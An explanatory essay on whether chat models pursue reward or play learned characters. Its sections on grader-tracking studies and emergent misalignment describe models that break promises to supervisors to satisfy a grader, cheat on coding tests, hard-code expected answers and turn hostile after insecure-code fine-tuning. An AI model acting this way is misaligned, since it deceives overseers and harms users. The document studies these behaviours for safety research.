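In early 2024, people who asked ChatGPT for a poem that didn't rhyme usually got one that did. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a note on the writer Gwern's website, describes models that refuse to write unrhymed poetry and subtly steer unrhymed text back towards rhyme. Similarly, a model that had agreed to tell an offensive joke might start the setup, then switch to a lecture on why such jokes are wrong.

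In an informal comparison that year, someone gave two models an opening that announced a non-rhyming poem in free verse. davinci-002, an older and much weaker model that OpenAI hadn't trained to follow instructions, wrote a clumsy, unrhymed poem about pizza, followed by an unrelated notice about a team of facilitators. The tester then added the title "Pizza" to GPT-4's opening so that the two poems would be comparable. The last four lines of GPT-4's poem ended in "meal", "real", "appeal" and "zeal". GPT-4 could identify rhyming words when asked, so the rhymes weren't simply due to an inability to recognize them.

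### The case for steering

One explanation is that rewarding whole replies teaches a model to steer its replies toward high scores. A base model only continues text, so if a blog post is likely to follow a poem, it writes the blog post. But when the reward depends on the finished reply, training favors early words that tend to lead to a good score. If so, a model whose reply has become risky should return to something safe.

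On this view, rhyming is a safe choice because raters reliably accept tidy verse, while the model, which processes tokens rather than sounds, is less reliable at other kinds of verse. Old jokes are safer than new ones for the same reason. Training scores each reply separately, so repeating a joke the user has already heard doesn't lower the score.

The formula for the best policy supports part of this argument. The formula gives the probability of a complete reply, but we can also use it to work out how the policy chooses each token. Write h for the text so far, including the prompt, and V(h) for the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the starting model might finish the reply from there. Adding up the probabilities of all replies that begin the same way gives

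π*(a | h) = π_ref(a | h) · V(h, a) / V(h),

where a is the next token and V(h, a) is the value of V once a has been added. A token becomes more likely than it was under the starting model if the replies that continue from it tend to score well.

Suppose a model is writing a four-stanza poem. At each stanza, the starting model has a 10% chance of beginning to rhyme, and once it begins, it continues. Let exp(r/β) be 10 for a poem that ends in rhyme and 1 for one that doesn't. If there are no rhymes before the last stanza, the average value of exp(r/β) under the starting model is V = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so the best policy begins to rhyme there with probability 0.1 × 10 / 1.9, or 53%. Working backwards from the last stanza gives the probabilities for the earlier ones.

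| Stanza | Chance of starting to rhyme, starting model | Chance of starting to rhyme, best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 24% |
| 2nd | 10% | 29% |
| 3rd | 10% | 37% |
| 4th | 10% | 53% |

The last column gives the chance when no earlier stanza has rhymed. Overall, 84% of the best policy's poems end in rhyme, against 34% of the starting model's. The best policy also becomes more likely to rhyme as fewer chances remain, which from outside looks very much like a model struggling to get back on track. A single reward at the end of the reply is enough to produce this pattern.

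### The case against reading aims off the training

The opposing argument is that a network need not aim at the score used to train it. This applies even to next-token prediction. Most of a network's layers compute intermediate results rather than output a token. Later predictions can use these results, and training adjusts the layers for those later uses too. When a story introduces a character, for example, it may help to store details that won't matter for several hundred words. It would be odd to say that this part of the computation wants to get the next word right.

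Defenders of the first view point out that every one of these adjustments starts from an error in predicting some token, so everything the network stores is there because it helped prediction. This explains how the computation got there, but it doesn't show that the network has prediction as a goal. Similarly, a model that returns to rhyme need not be thinking about its rating.

A small test from 2024 shows how hard it is to infer a model's aims from its behavior. Someone asked chat models to guess whether a number was 1 or 0, answering "1" for a guess of 1 and a string of random letters for a guess of 0. A model that valued predictable text might avoid the random letters. GPT-4 avoided them every time, while Claude 3 wrote them every time. Both models had been trained to predict enormous amounts of text, so if that training generally created such an aim, it should have appeared in both.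 The difference more likely comes from post-training, though the test can't show whether GPT-4 had acquired an aim or a habit.

### A habit's history and its present cause

Biologists give two kinds of explanation for why a warbler flies south in autumn. The evolutionary cause is that warblers that stayed behind tended to starve when the insects disappeared. The immediate cause is that shorter days change the bird's hormones. Both explanations are correct, and neither requires the bird to know about starvation.

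The claim that a chat model's habit survived because it scored well is about the model's history. It can be true even if the model isn't trying to score well when it writes a reply.

The mathematics is almost the same in the two fields. If a type of animal makes up a share p of a population and leaves w offspring per animal, its share of the next generation is p · w / w̄, where w̄ is the average number of offspring across the population. Replacing p with π_ref(y|x), w with exp(r/β) and w̄ with Z(x) gives the formula for the best policy. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) describes a similar connection for a simple learner that gives more weight to responses that succeed. Neither equation includes anything about what the animal or the model is trying to achieve.

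The four-stanza poem illustrates the difference. One model might follow a learned rule that rhyme should become more likely the longer a poem has gone without it. Another might estimate before each stanza how a grader would rate the finished poem, and choose the stanza accordingly. If the estimates are good, both models write the same poems equally often. Only the second is trying to get a high score in the ordinary sense, and only the second would change its poems if it began to predict that graders would rate rhyme lower.

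### Turner's argument about reward

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target. He meant that a network trained by reinforcement learning will not in general come to care mainly about reward. He pointed out that a training program uses the reward, which is a number, to change the network's parameters, rather than giving it to the network as a treat. This change makes the computations that led to the reward more likely to happen again.

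Suppose a robot gets a reward for putting trash in a bin. While it works, its computations are about trash, bins and where to put its gripper, so training strengthens those computations. Training can strengthen a plan like "do this because it brings reward" only if the robot already has such a plan. Likewise, if we trained the robot in a blue room, we wouldn't expect it to come to value blue walls, even though they were present at every reward.

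Turner argues that selecting for high reward doesn't necessarily produce networks that pursue reward, just as evolution selected for reproduction but people generally don't try to have as many descendants as possible. Selection also can't separate things that always occur together. If the exit of a maze is the only red object in it, training selects equally for seeking reward, reaching the exit and approaching red things.

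Textbook proofs don't settle whether the model is trying to get a high score. Some show that reinforcement learning eventually finds the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that the learner tries every option often enough. Real learners try only a small fraction of their options. If someone who learned from pleasure did try every option often enough, they would end up taking whichever drug felt best, even if it was on the other side of the world.

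*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on a forum, records that Gwern disputed the scope of Turner's claim, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection is strongest for systems that search ahead when they act, such as chess and Go programs, because they compare possible moves by their predicted outcomes. Turner had limited his argument mainly to methods that adjust a policy directly from its rewards. The recipe with 16 replies per prompt is one of these, so the objection is weaker for many chat models. But a network could learn to predict and compare outcomes internally, whatever method trained it.

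Part of the dispute comes from the word "goal". *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the state that an agent acts to bring about from the measure of success that guides its learning. People learn while they act, so the two are easy to confuse. But a chat model whose training has ended is no longer learning when it replies to a user. The reward measured its success during training, and whether it now acts to bring about high ratings is a separate question.

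The same essay argues that evolution is an unhelpful comparison on this point, because people are born with few specific aims and learn most of their aims from feedback during their lives. A child whose parents praise her for tidying is a closer parallel. She may come to like tidy rooms, or she may come to like praise and tidy only when someone is looking. Both outcomes are familiar, which suggests that reward can become a goal but doesn't have to.

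Turner gave up one of his arguments in 2025. He had assumed that a network would have no concept of reward when reinforcement learning began, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But a language model's pretraining text already covers reward, graders and AI systems that chase high scores. The model can therefore reason about its grader from the start of reinforcement learning, and if that reasoning raises its score, training will reinforce it.

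He now considers models that pursue reward more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one that prefers reward to completing its task. He distinguishes pursuing the reward itself from finding an unintended way to earn it, for instance by writing the expected answers into a program so that it passes its tests. He thinks nearly all observed reward hacking is of the second kind.

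After that concession, the argument still refutes the claim that a model must want reward because reward trained it. But it no longer gives much reason to think that language models won't want reward, so we need experiments to settle the question.

### "Just a next-token predictor"

People reason the same way about likelihood when they call a chat model "just a next-token predictor". Scott Alexander's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, from February 2026, argues that this confuses levels of explanation. Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce, partly by giving them brains that learn. According to the theory of predictive coding, those brains learn largely by predicting their next sensory input. Yet someone working out a sum is thinking about steps such as carrying the one, not about reproduction or her next sensation.

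Alexander compares AI companies to evolution and next-token prediction to the brain's predictions. Below these two levels are the methods that learning produced, and below those is the odd machinery that carries them out. His example is Anthropic's study of how Claude decides where to break a line of text. The network represents the number of characters so far along a twisted curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares it with the line's width using what amounts to a rotation. This is nothing like looking up how often a line break follows a certain word.

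The example shows that "predicts the next token" explains very little about how the network makes the prediction. It doesn't show that the network does anything other than predict, since a line break is itself a token and counting characters is a good way to predict it. The comparison with people also depends on a still-debated theory of the brain, but the argument about levels would hold without it.

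Grzankowski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking what a model is for. They hold that a thing's function is what people designed or developed it to do, and that this can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after children took to playing with it and the manufacturer added colors and molds. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but on this account its function is still to displace water, because the company designed it for that and hasn't changed the basic product to make it lubricate better.

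If we classify a model by what developers optimized it for, a base model is a next-token predictor. A chat model was also trained to answer questions and satisfy users, so next-token prediction describes only part of what it was optimized for. Anyone who insists that next-token prediction is what "really" happens has to explain why that description is better than saying the model only multiplies numbers.

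Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that token prediction can't explain why models are good at different things. Suppose one model answers questions about baseball well and another gives good baking advice. Both predict tokens, so that can't be why the first is bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. They compare explaining models this way to attempts to explain evolution entirely by competition between genes, which leave out how genes work together in a genome and how organisms develop. Similarly, saying that a model produces text token by token describes how it assembles a paragraph, but leaves out what it has learned about how words, sentences and answers fit together.

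These arguments count against the word "just", but they don't show that a model has aims of its own. A heart has the function of pumping blood without trying to do anything, and a chat model could have the function of satisfying raters in the same sense. Alexander's argument that a network trained to predict need not think about prediction applies equally to rewards, so a network trained on ratings need not think about ratings. Some may still do so, because training can produce any kind of method, including one that estimates a rating.

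### Evidence that some models track their graders

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether models try to get a high score. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior. They count a model as reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior, so a model that earns high rewards from habit doesn't qualify.

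A model that seeks a high score and one that tries to do what its developer wants will act alike when the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants. To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents to change what each copy believed. In one set, an automatic grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

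The models were checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

A rough model shows what this comparison measures. Let G be +1 if the documents say that the grader rewards finishing and −1 if it rewards honesty, and let D be the same for the developer's leadership. Suppose the log-odds of breaking the promise are

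a + g·G + d·D,

where a is the model's general tendency and g and d are the weights it gives to the two parties. One copy has G = 1 and D = −1, and the other has the reverse. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 2(g − d).

Documents about honesty may make a model more honest whoever they mention. On the earlier checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises. Comparing the two sets cancels this general tendency and shows how much more weight the model gives the grader than the developer. In log-odds, that gap is about 0.7 for the earlier checkpoint and 4.2 for the later one. A model that gave both parties equally heavy weight would show no gap, so the test can miss some models that track their graders.

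Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of programming style, such as double or single quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader's side grew during training. When they set users against developers, with no grader involved, the gap between the two stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing whatever the documents said.

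Another comparison used versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. Documents about the grader shifted the original model's behavior by 33 percentage points on average. For a version trained to cheat on tests, the shift was 86 points. The version that had learned to exploit a grader in some tasks was therefore also more influenced by information about graders in others.

Some models also write about graders in their reasoning without special prompting. On tests designed to elicit such reasoning, Højmark and colleagues found it in 30–32% of transcripts from two o3 checkpoints, and found final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Some of those actions must therefore have come without any written reasoning about graders. The researchers also cite reports from Anthropic that early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their answers to it.

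Written reasoning of this kind is suggestive but hard to interpret. A model that writes "To get a high score, I should do this" may be reporting an aim, loosely saying "to do this well", or imitating what people have written about AI systems. The experiment with two sets of documents is stronger evidence because it tested what happens when the model's belief is changed.

The evidence is still limited, because the o3 checkpoints were not the model that OpenAI released and all the tasks involved programming or similar work. The study's definition also covers both a model that wants a high score for its own sake and one that wants it as a means to something else. The results therefore contradict the general claim that language models never let beliefs about graders guide them, but not Turner's narrower prediction about models that prefer reward to completing the task.

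Other models trained by reward give quite different reasons for what they do. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) first trained a small open model to follow a written set of rules, then rewarded it for breaking some of them. It learned to break them, and ended up giving harmful answers nearly as often as a model that had only the second stage of training. But when it gave a harmful answer, it argued in its reasoning that its rules didn't apply in 92% of cases. The model that had only the second stage did this in 34% of cases and often gave no justification.

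The same rewards explain why both models learned to give harmful answers. Their reasoning suggests that the immediate causes differed, since the model with rules was arguing about the rules. Models often leave the real cause out of their reasoning, so an unwritten estimate of the score could also have played a part. Still, Khursheed and colleagues' results are what we'd expect if training strengthened any line of thought that ended in the rewarded answer.

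### Telling the two apart in a dialogue

Suppose a user asks for an unrhymed poem for a birthday card and, over several turns, each new verse rhymes a little more. We can't tell from this drift whether the model is trying to get a high score, because we would expect the same drift if the model had learned a habit of rhyming or if it was estimating the score. Cutting the rhyming lines and checking whether rhyme returns doesn't help much either.

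Changing what the model believes about graders would help answer this question. One could train one copy on documents saying that graders reward rhyme and users dislike it, and another on documents saying the reverse, then ask both for the unrhymed poem. The two copies should rhyme about equally often if rhyming is only a habit, but the first should rhyme more if the model rhymes to get a high score. Another pair of copies could be trained on the same claims about a poetry society that grades nothing, to check that the effect depends on the opinions being those of graders.

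A sharper test is to give the model a reason to do something that no reward has ever strengthened. If, according to the documents, graders now favor poems in which the first letters of the lines spell a name, a model aiming for a high score should start writing them, even for a user who asked for something else. A model that rhymes only out of habit would have no reason to do so.

Long conversations provide another test. One copy of the model could be told, through its documents, that graders read only the last reply of a conversation, and another copy that they read every reply. If the model aims at a high score, the first copy should save its effort for the last reply, provided it can tell when the conversation is about to end, and the second should avoid telling the same joke twice. A habit formed by scoring single replies would not produce this difference.

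Someone without access to the training could state the grader's preference in the conversation, but the result would be harder to interpret. If the user says that a grader likes blunt replies and the model becomes blunt, it may have taken the remark as an instruction. The user could instead ask for warm replies and mention that the grader likes blunt ones. A blunt reply would then be some evidence that the model prioritizes the grader's preference over the user's request.

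A warm reply would prove nothing, because the model may have guessed that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues quote a model that sided with the user on the grounds that graders would reward this, so they put the beliefs into training documents rather than into the prompt.

They also warn that reward-seeking can depend on the situation. A model may reason about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training, but in ordinary chat rely on rules of thumb about pleasing users. Their experiments therefore give little reason to think that a model complimenting a birthday card is thinking about its rating. A learned habit is enough to explain the compliment, unless changing the model's beliefs about its graders also changes how often it gives such compliments.

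## When does the model's character explain more than its scores?

Suppose a developer rewards a model for complimenting birthday cards, and the model also becomes gentler about essays, which no grader scored. The formula for the best policy can't predict this, because it treats each prompt separately. But we often make similar predictions about people, such as that someone who gushes over a card will probably go easy on an essay too.

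In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that we can predict chat models in much the same way. On their account, a base model learns to write many characters, or personas, because predicting text requires it. These include real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine the replies users see.

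The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which David gives his former colleague Linda a lukewarm reference because he wants the same job. To write this, a model needs some way to track what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. After post-training, it can use the same abilities to write the Assistant's lines.

Marks and his co-authors don't claim that the idea is new. In 2022, Andreas and a writer known as janus described language models as simulators of many characters, and Shanahan and colleagues did the same in 2023. In 2025, the blogger nostalgebraist argued that developers had never coherently defined the Assistant. As *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarizes the argument, the model fills the gaps in this character with patterns from its training data.

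### What sort of character would say this?

Under the persona selection model, we predict the effect of training on a prompt x and a reply y by asking, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" Training on the pair should make the Assistant more like that character.

An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a model gives 99% probability to the Assistant being an honest programmer and 1% to its being a malicious one. When a user asks for ordinary code, the honest programmer leaves a security hole 2% of the time and the malicious one 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, after one example with a hole, the probability of the malicious programmer is

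0.01 × 0.6 / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.02), or about 23%.

A second example raises the malicious programmer's probability to 90%. Suppose instead that the user asks for code with a security hole, perhaps to teach a class, and that the honest programmer supplies it 90% of the time and the malicious one 95%. After two of these examples, the malicious programmer's probability is still only about 1.1%, although the code may be identical.

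Careless programmers leave security holes too, so the result depends on which characters the base model can write and how strongly it associates each with bad code. Marks and colleagues also think the evidence doesn't fully support the view that all fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating.

### Insecure code and hostile conversation

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the assistant always wrote insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, an effect called emergent misalignment.

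*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment's two controls. The first trained the model on the same requests with secure code. The second used the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned. The second matters most here because training raised the log-likelihood of the same replies and only the requests had changed.

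Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the effect with four open models. They fine-tuned each on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, or on the same number of good answers. They then asked the models eight unrelated, open-ended questions 30 times each, and an LLM judge rated the answers. Models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17–35% of the time, compared with 0–0.4% for models trained on good advice.

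If a model was trained to give bad medical advice, we can use the persona rule to predict roughly what it will say when someone asks for its wish, because a person who knowingly gives harmful advice is more likely to have other bad intentions. We can't predict this from the log-likelihood of the advice. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* applies the same reasoning to a version of Claude that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then expressed a desire for world domination.

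*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives a rival explanation in its subtitle, that narrow fine-tuning "erodes safety alignment". Harmful examples in particular might undo earlier safety training without making the model write a malicious character. Fine-tuning in general can't be the cause, because the control models had the same amount.

### Villains in the network

Vetter and colleagues looked for such a character using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into thousands of separate patterns called features. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features connected with sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay, and weakened features for refusals and for identifying as an assistant. So the fine-tuning may have weakened the model's safety training while strengthening another character.

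Vetter and colleagues then changed individual features directly. In a version of Gemma 3 27B trained on good advice, strengthening one feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, more often than harmful fine-tuning had. In a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature for claiming the assistant's role reduced misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. Only about a fifth of the features they had picked as promising caused coherent misalignment, but randomly chosen features almost never did.

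Such features seem to come from pretraining. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the feature that most strongly made GPT-4o misaligned was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents and found that their features responded to stories about villains and domination.

However, fine-tuning on those human-written documents mostly made the models incoherent and didn't reliably make them misaligned. Training on questions and answers that another model wrote from the same documents produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers, compared with about 4% when the questions and answers came from random documents. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the Assistant's role, and that questions and answers do this better than web pages. But a model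 also wrote these answers, while people wrote the documents, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the format from the effect of who wrote the text.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about human characters, and in some cases the Assistant picked up traits from characters it resembled. In an older experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, a model was trained on many statements saying that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to reply as Pangolin, it replied in German, although it had never trained on such a reply. In both cases, training raised the likelihood of the training text, but nobody had rewarded the Assistant for behaving this way.

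### Asking for the bad behavior

If training on insecure code makes a model hostile because of what the code implies about the programmer, then asking for insecure code during training should prevent the hostility. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea with GPT-4.1 in *Inoculation Prompting*. They put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example, then tested the model without that line. Misalignment fell substantially, and the model still wrote insecure code.

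The content of the added line mattered. A line that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a very similar line that didn't mention them did not work.

In the simplest experiment, which involved no malice, a model trained on math answers, half in Spanish and half in French, answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40% of the time. When the line "You always speak in Spanish" came before the Spanish examples during training, the model answered only in French once the line was removed.

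Tan and colleagues suggest an explanation based on likelihood, in which the added line makes the examples less surprising, so training has less to change. If the next token has probability p, raising its log-likelihood pushes up the network's raw score for that token with a strength of 1 − p. The push is 0.95 for a token with a probability of 5%, but only 0.1 for one with a probability of 90%. In a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that prompts work better when they elicit the unwanted behavior more strongly before training, as this explanation predicts.

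Likelihood can therefore explain how much the model changes, whether the change is toward Spanish or toward malice. It doesn't explain why a model trained on insecure code without the added line becomes hostile instead of just writing worse code. We still need to know which traits go together with insecure code in the characters the model has learned.

Another of Tan and colleagues' experiments is a problem for the persona rule. They trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became misaligned too. Few people would have predicted that from the examples. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model somehow detects malign intent in them, but the rule can explain any result if we choose the character afterwards.

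Researchers could make the rule easier to disprove by first testing the base model, before any fine-tuning. They could have it continue interviews with people who like out-of-tune recorders and count how often it portrays these people as hostile. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) examines the more general question of how much of a chat model's behavior we can learn from its base model.

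### One character or several?

Dubiński and colleagues tested several ways of preventing emergent misalignment, including mixing harmful examples with good ones. They found that some models that seemed free of it still showed it when a question resembled the training examples.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
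| GPT-4.1, secure code | near 0% | near 0% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% good chat replies | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% good recipes | 0% | 8.7% on one question |

In the last row, the model gave misaligned answers to someone who was bored on a fishing trip, but not to someone bored on a road trip. (The second row is less secure than it looks, because GPT-4o with the same training gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time.)

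These results don't fit the idea of a single Assistant whose character gets better or worse. Dubiński and colleagues use the term "conditional personas", meaning that the model writes different characters depending on small cues. This account still relies on characters, but it makes prediction harder because we also need to know which cues the model has learned.

The cues can have little to do with character. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code after the "malicious, evil" line also gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The prompt's resemblance to the training line is a simpler explanation than its usual meaning, which would make the Assistant more honest. Both lines begin with "You are a" and describe an AI.

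### Language that nobody is known to have rewarded

When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Marks and colleagues attribute this to the many human characters in the training text. But the likelihood of these phrases can explain the reply without a character, because people wrote nearly all the text about human evolution and usually wrote "our ancestors".

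Likelihood is less useful for explaining why a Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie", or why OpenAI's o3 has claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A reward for sounding helpful might fail to penalize such claims, but it wouldn't explain a detail like the tie. The claims make more sense if the models were playing a human shopkeeper and a human programmer.

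Chat models also express emotion. Claude models express distress when users keep asking for harmful content, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has expressed panic while playing Pokémon, apparently making worse decisions at those times. Marks and colleagues say they know of no way that Claude's post-training would directly reward such expressions. They work for the company that trains Claude, so their claim is informed, but training could still encourage these expressions indirectly. For example, if raters prefer warm replies, training might make all emotional language more common.

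*Gemma Needs Help* (2026) concluded that post-training amplifies distress in at least one family of models, Gemma. It gave the base and chat versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo the beginning of a reply and had each continue it 50 times. Gemma's base model may have supplied the emotional language, but something in later training made the Assistant use it more.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers can detect emotion in a text equally well from the internal activity of base models and chat models, and takes this as support for the persona selection model. The finding supports the claim that chat models inherit their representations of emotion from base models, but it can't explain why one chat model panics more than another.

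### Drifting away from the Assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how three open models represent the Assistant relative to other characters. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They averaged these for each role and looked for the direction in which the averages differed most.

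In all three models, this direction had bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other, with the model's ordinary Assistant close to the consultants. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activations minus the average over the other roles. When they added this axis to the activations of two base models and had them complete "My job is to", the models wrote more about supportive professions such as therapist and consultant, and less about religious callings. Post-training therefore seems to have built the Assistant partly from helpful human characters already present in the base model.

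*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for individual traits, taken from early base checkpoints, still controlled those traits after post-training. Post-training did weaken some of the traits, mainly during direct preference optimization. Training on people's preferences therefore reduced traits that likelihood training had created.

Lu and colleagues also tracked the model's position on the axis during conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model playing the user. The model stayed close to its usual position when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved far from the Assistant's end of the axis when the user talked about emotional problems or asked about the model's own awareness. This happened in all three models they tested, with three different models playing the user.

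The user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. The drift therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on a steady accumulation of the model's own replies, though the user's messages were also responses to those replies.

To find out whether this drift affects behavior, Lu and colleagues kept the activations from moving too far from the Assistant. If h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed, the program replaces h with

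h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along the axis. With a limit of 5, a position of 7 stays as it is, and a position of 2 becomes 5. On prompts that tell a model to play a harmful character, this reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

They also replayed whole conversations. In one, a user became convinced that Qwen 3 32B was awakening, and the model wrote that the user was "touching the edges of something real". Given the same user messages with the limit in place, it replied more cautiously. The internal drift was therefore a cause of the bad replies and not just a sign of them. But steering toward the Assistant may also restore safe behavior learned from rewards, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of character from the effect of reward.

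Rewarding single replies doesn't obviously explain why conversations about philosophy and therapy cause drift when coding conversations don't. Post-training may include many coding questions but few long conversations about loneliness. If so, gaps in the training would explain which conversations cause drift, and the characters the model learned earlier would explain what it drifts toward.

When Lu and colleagues pushed models very far from the Assistant, the writing often became mystical and theatrical. This resembles the spiritual talk between two copies of Claude, but they didn't test Claude, so the similarity is only a reason to investigate further. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* connects such cases to training scores, suggesting that a model without a human partner settles into the behavior its training reinforced most.

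Coding doesn't always keep a model in character. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organizations on a coding session with thousands of steps, far longer than Lu and colleagues' conversations. Some models drifted substantially and others hardly at all, and being a reasoning model didn't explain the difference.

### What the character leaves unexplained

Marks and colleagues list several behaviors that don't look like any human character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Models have also said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. A search program can find strings of near-gibberish that get a model to comply with harmful requests.

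Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is trying to write a sensible Assistant and failing, like an author who gives a character a wrong fact by mistake. That is plausible for arithmetic, but if human-like behavior supports the theory and other behavior counts as bad writing, very little could count against it. The theory needs an independent measure of what the model can write.

Some evidence suggests that post-training shapes more than the Assistant character and also affects what the model writes as the user. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a harmless probability question and a plan to poison a city's water. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the base model typically gave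 each result a roughly 50% chance.

A training score could also affect which character the model plays. Suppose a company rewards a model for keeping users engaged, and the model learns to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. No character has to want the user's attention, so studying each one's personality would miss the pattern, and the reward would explain more than any of the characters. Marks and colleagues call this possible switching mechanism a router.

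The model's character also explains verbal tics poorly. A playful character might mention goblins, but it is hard to think of a kind of person who also brings up pigeons and raccoons, whatever the subject. The "Okay" and "galactic" habits in Baldo and colleagues' experiments also make more sense as products of the reward than as character traits.

Such cases may become more common as developers train longer with rewards, because the more a model learns in post-training, the less of its behavior has to come from characters in the base model. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *The persona selection model* pointed to a scenario in which reward training comes to use more computing power than pretraining. Marks and colleagues write that the persona selection model didn't seem to become a worse guide to behavior during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they call this an intuition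 and are unsure whether it will last.

The same post describes views of what lies behind the Assistant, from a neutral simulator to an alien agent wearing a mask. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a skeptical reply, compares this list to free association. The criticism is partly fair, because Marks and colleagues say their own observations do little to decide between the views.

### How rewards select a character

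The two explanations overlap because likelihood training produced the characters and rewards helped select one. We can see how by writing the starting model as a mixture of characters. If w_c is the probability that the model writes as character c after prompt x, and π_c(y|x) is the probability that this character gives reply y, then

π_ref(y|x) = Σ w_c · π_c(y|x).

Putting this into the formula for the best policy changes each character's share from w_c to

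w_c · V_c(x) / Z(x), where V_c(x) = Σ π_c(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

The first sum runs over characters and the second over replies. V_c is high for characters whose replies tend to score well, so rewarding replies also selects for those characters, even if no grader has thought about character.

For the birthday card, suppose the starting model writes as a gushing friend 20% of the time and as a dry editor 80%. The friend gives a compliment in 90% of replies and the editor in 5%. If a compliment earns 1 point of reward and β is 1, the friend's V is 0.1 + 0.9e, or about 2.55, and the editor's is about 1.09. The friend's share of replies rises from 20% to about 37%, and the share of replies with a compliment rises from 22% to about 43%.

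We would get the same 43% without mentioning characters, so characters add nothing to the explanation of compliments on cards. They matter when the user brings an essay. If no reward applied to essays, the formula gives no prediction for them, whereas the persona selection model predicts that the friend's share will rise there too, and that everything else the friend tends to do will become more common.

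More compliments on essays wouldn't be enough to confirm that the model's character is the explanation, because a single habit can spread to prompts without the reward, as mentions of goblins did. A change in character should also affect other habits, such as by softening criticism or prompting more talk about family. To test this, one could reward one copy of the model for compliments and another for an equally rare quirk that suggests no particular kind of person, then ask both for a frank opinion of a bad essay. If only the first copy has become gentler, the character explains something that the reward for compliments doesn't.
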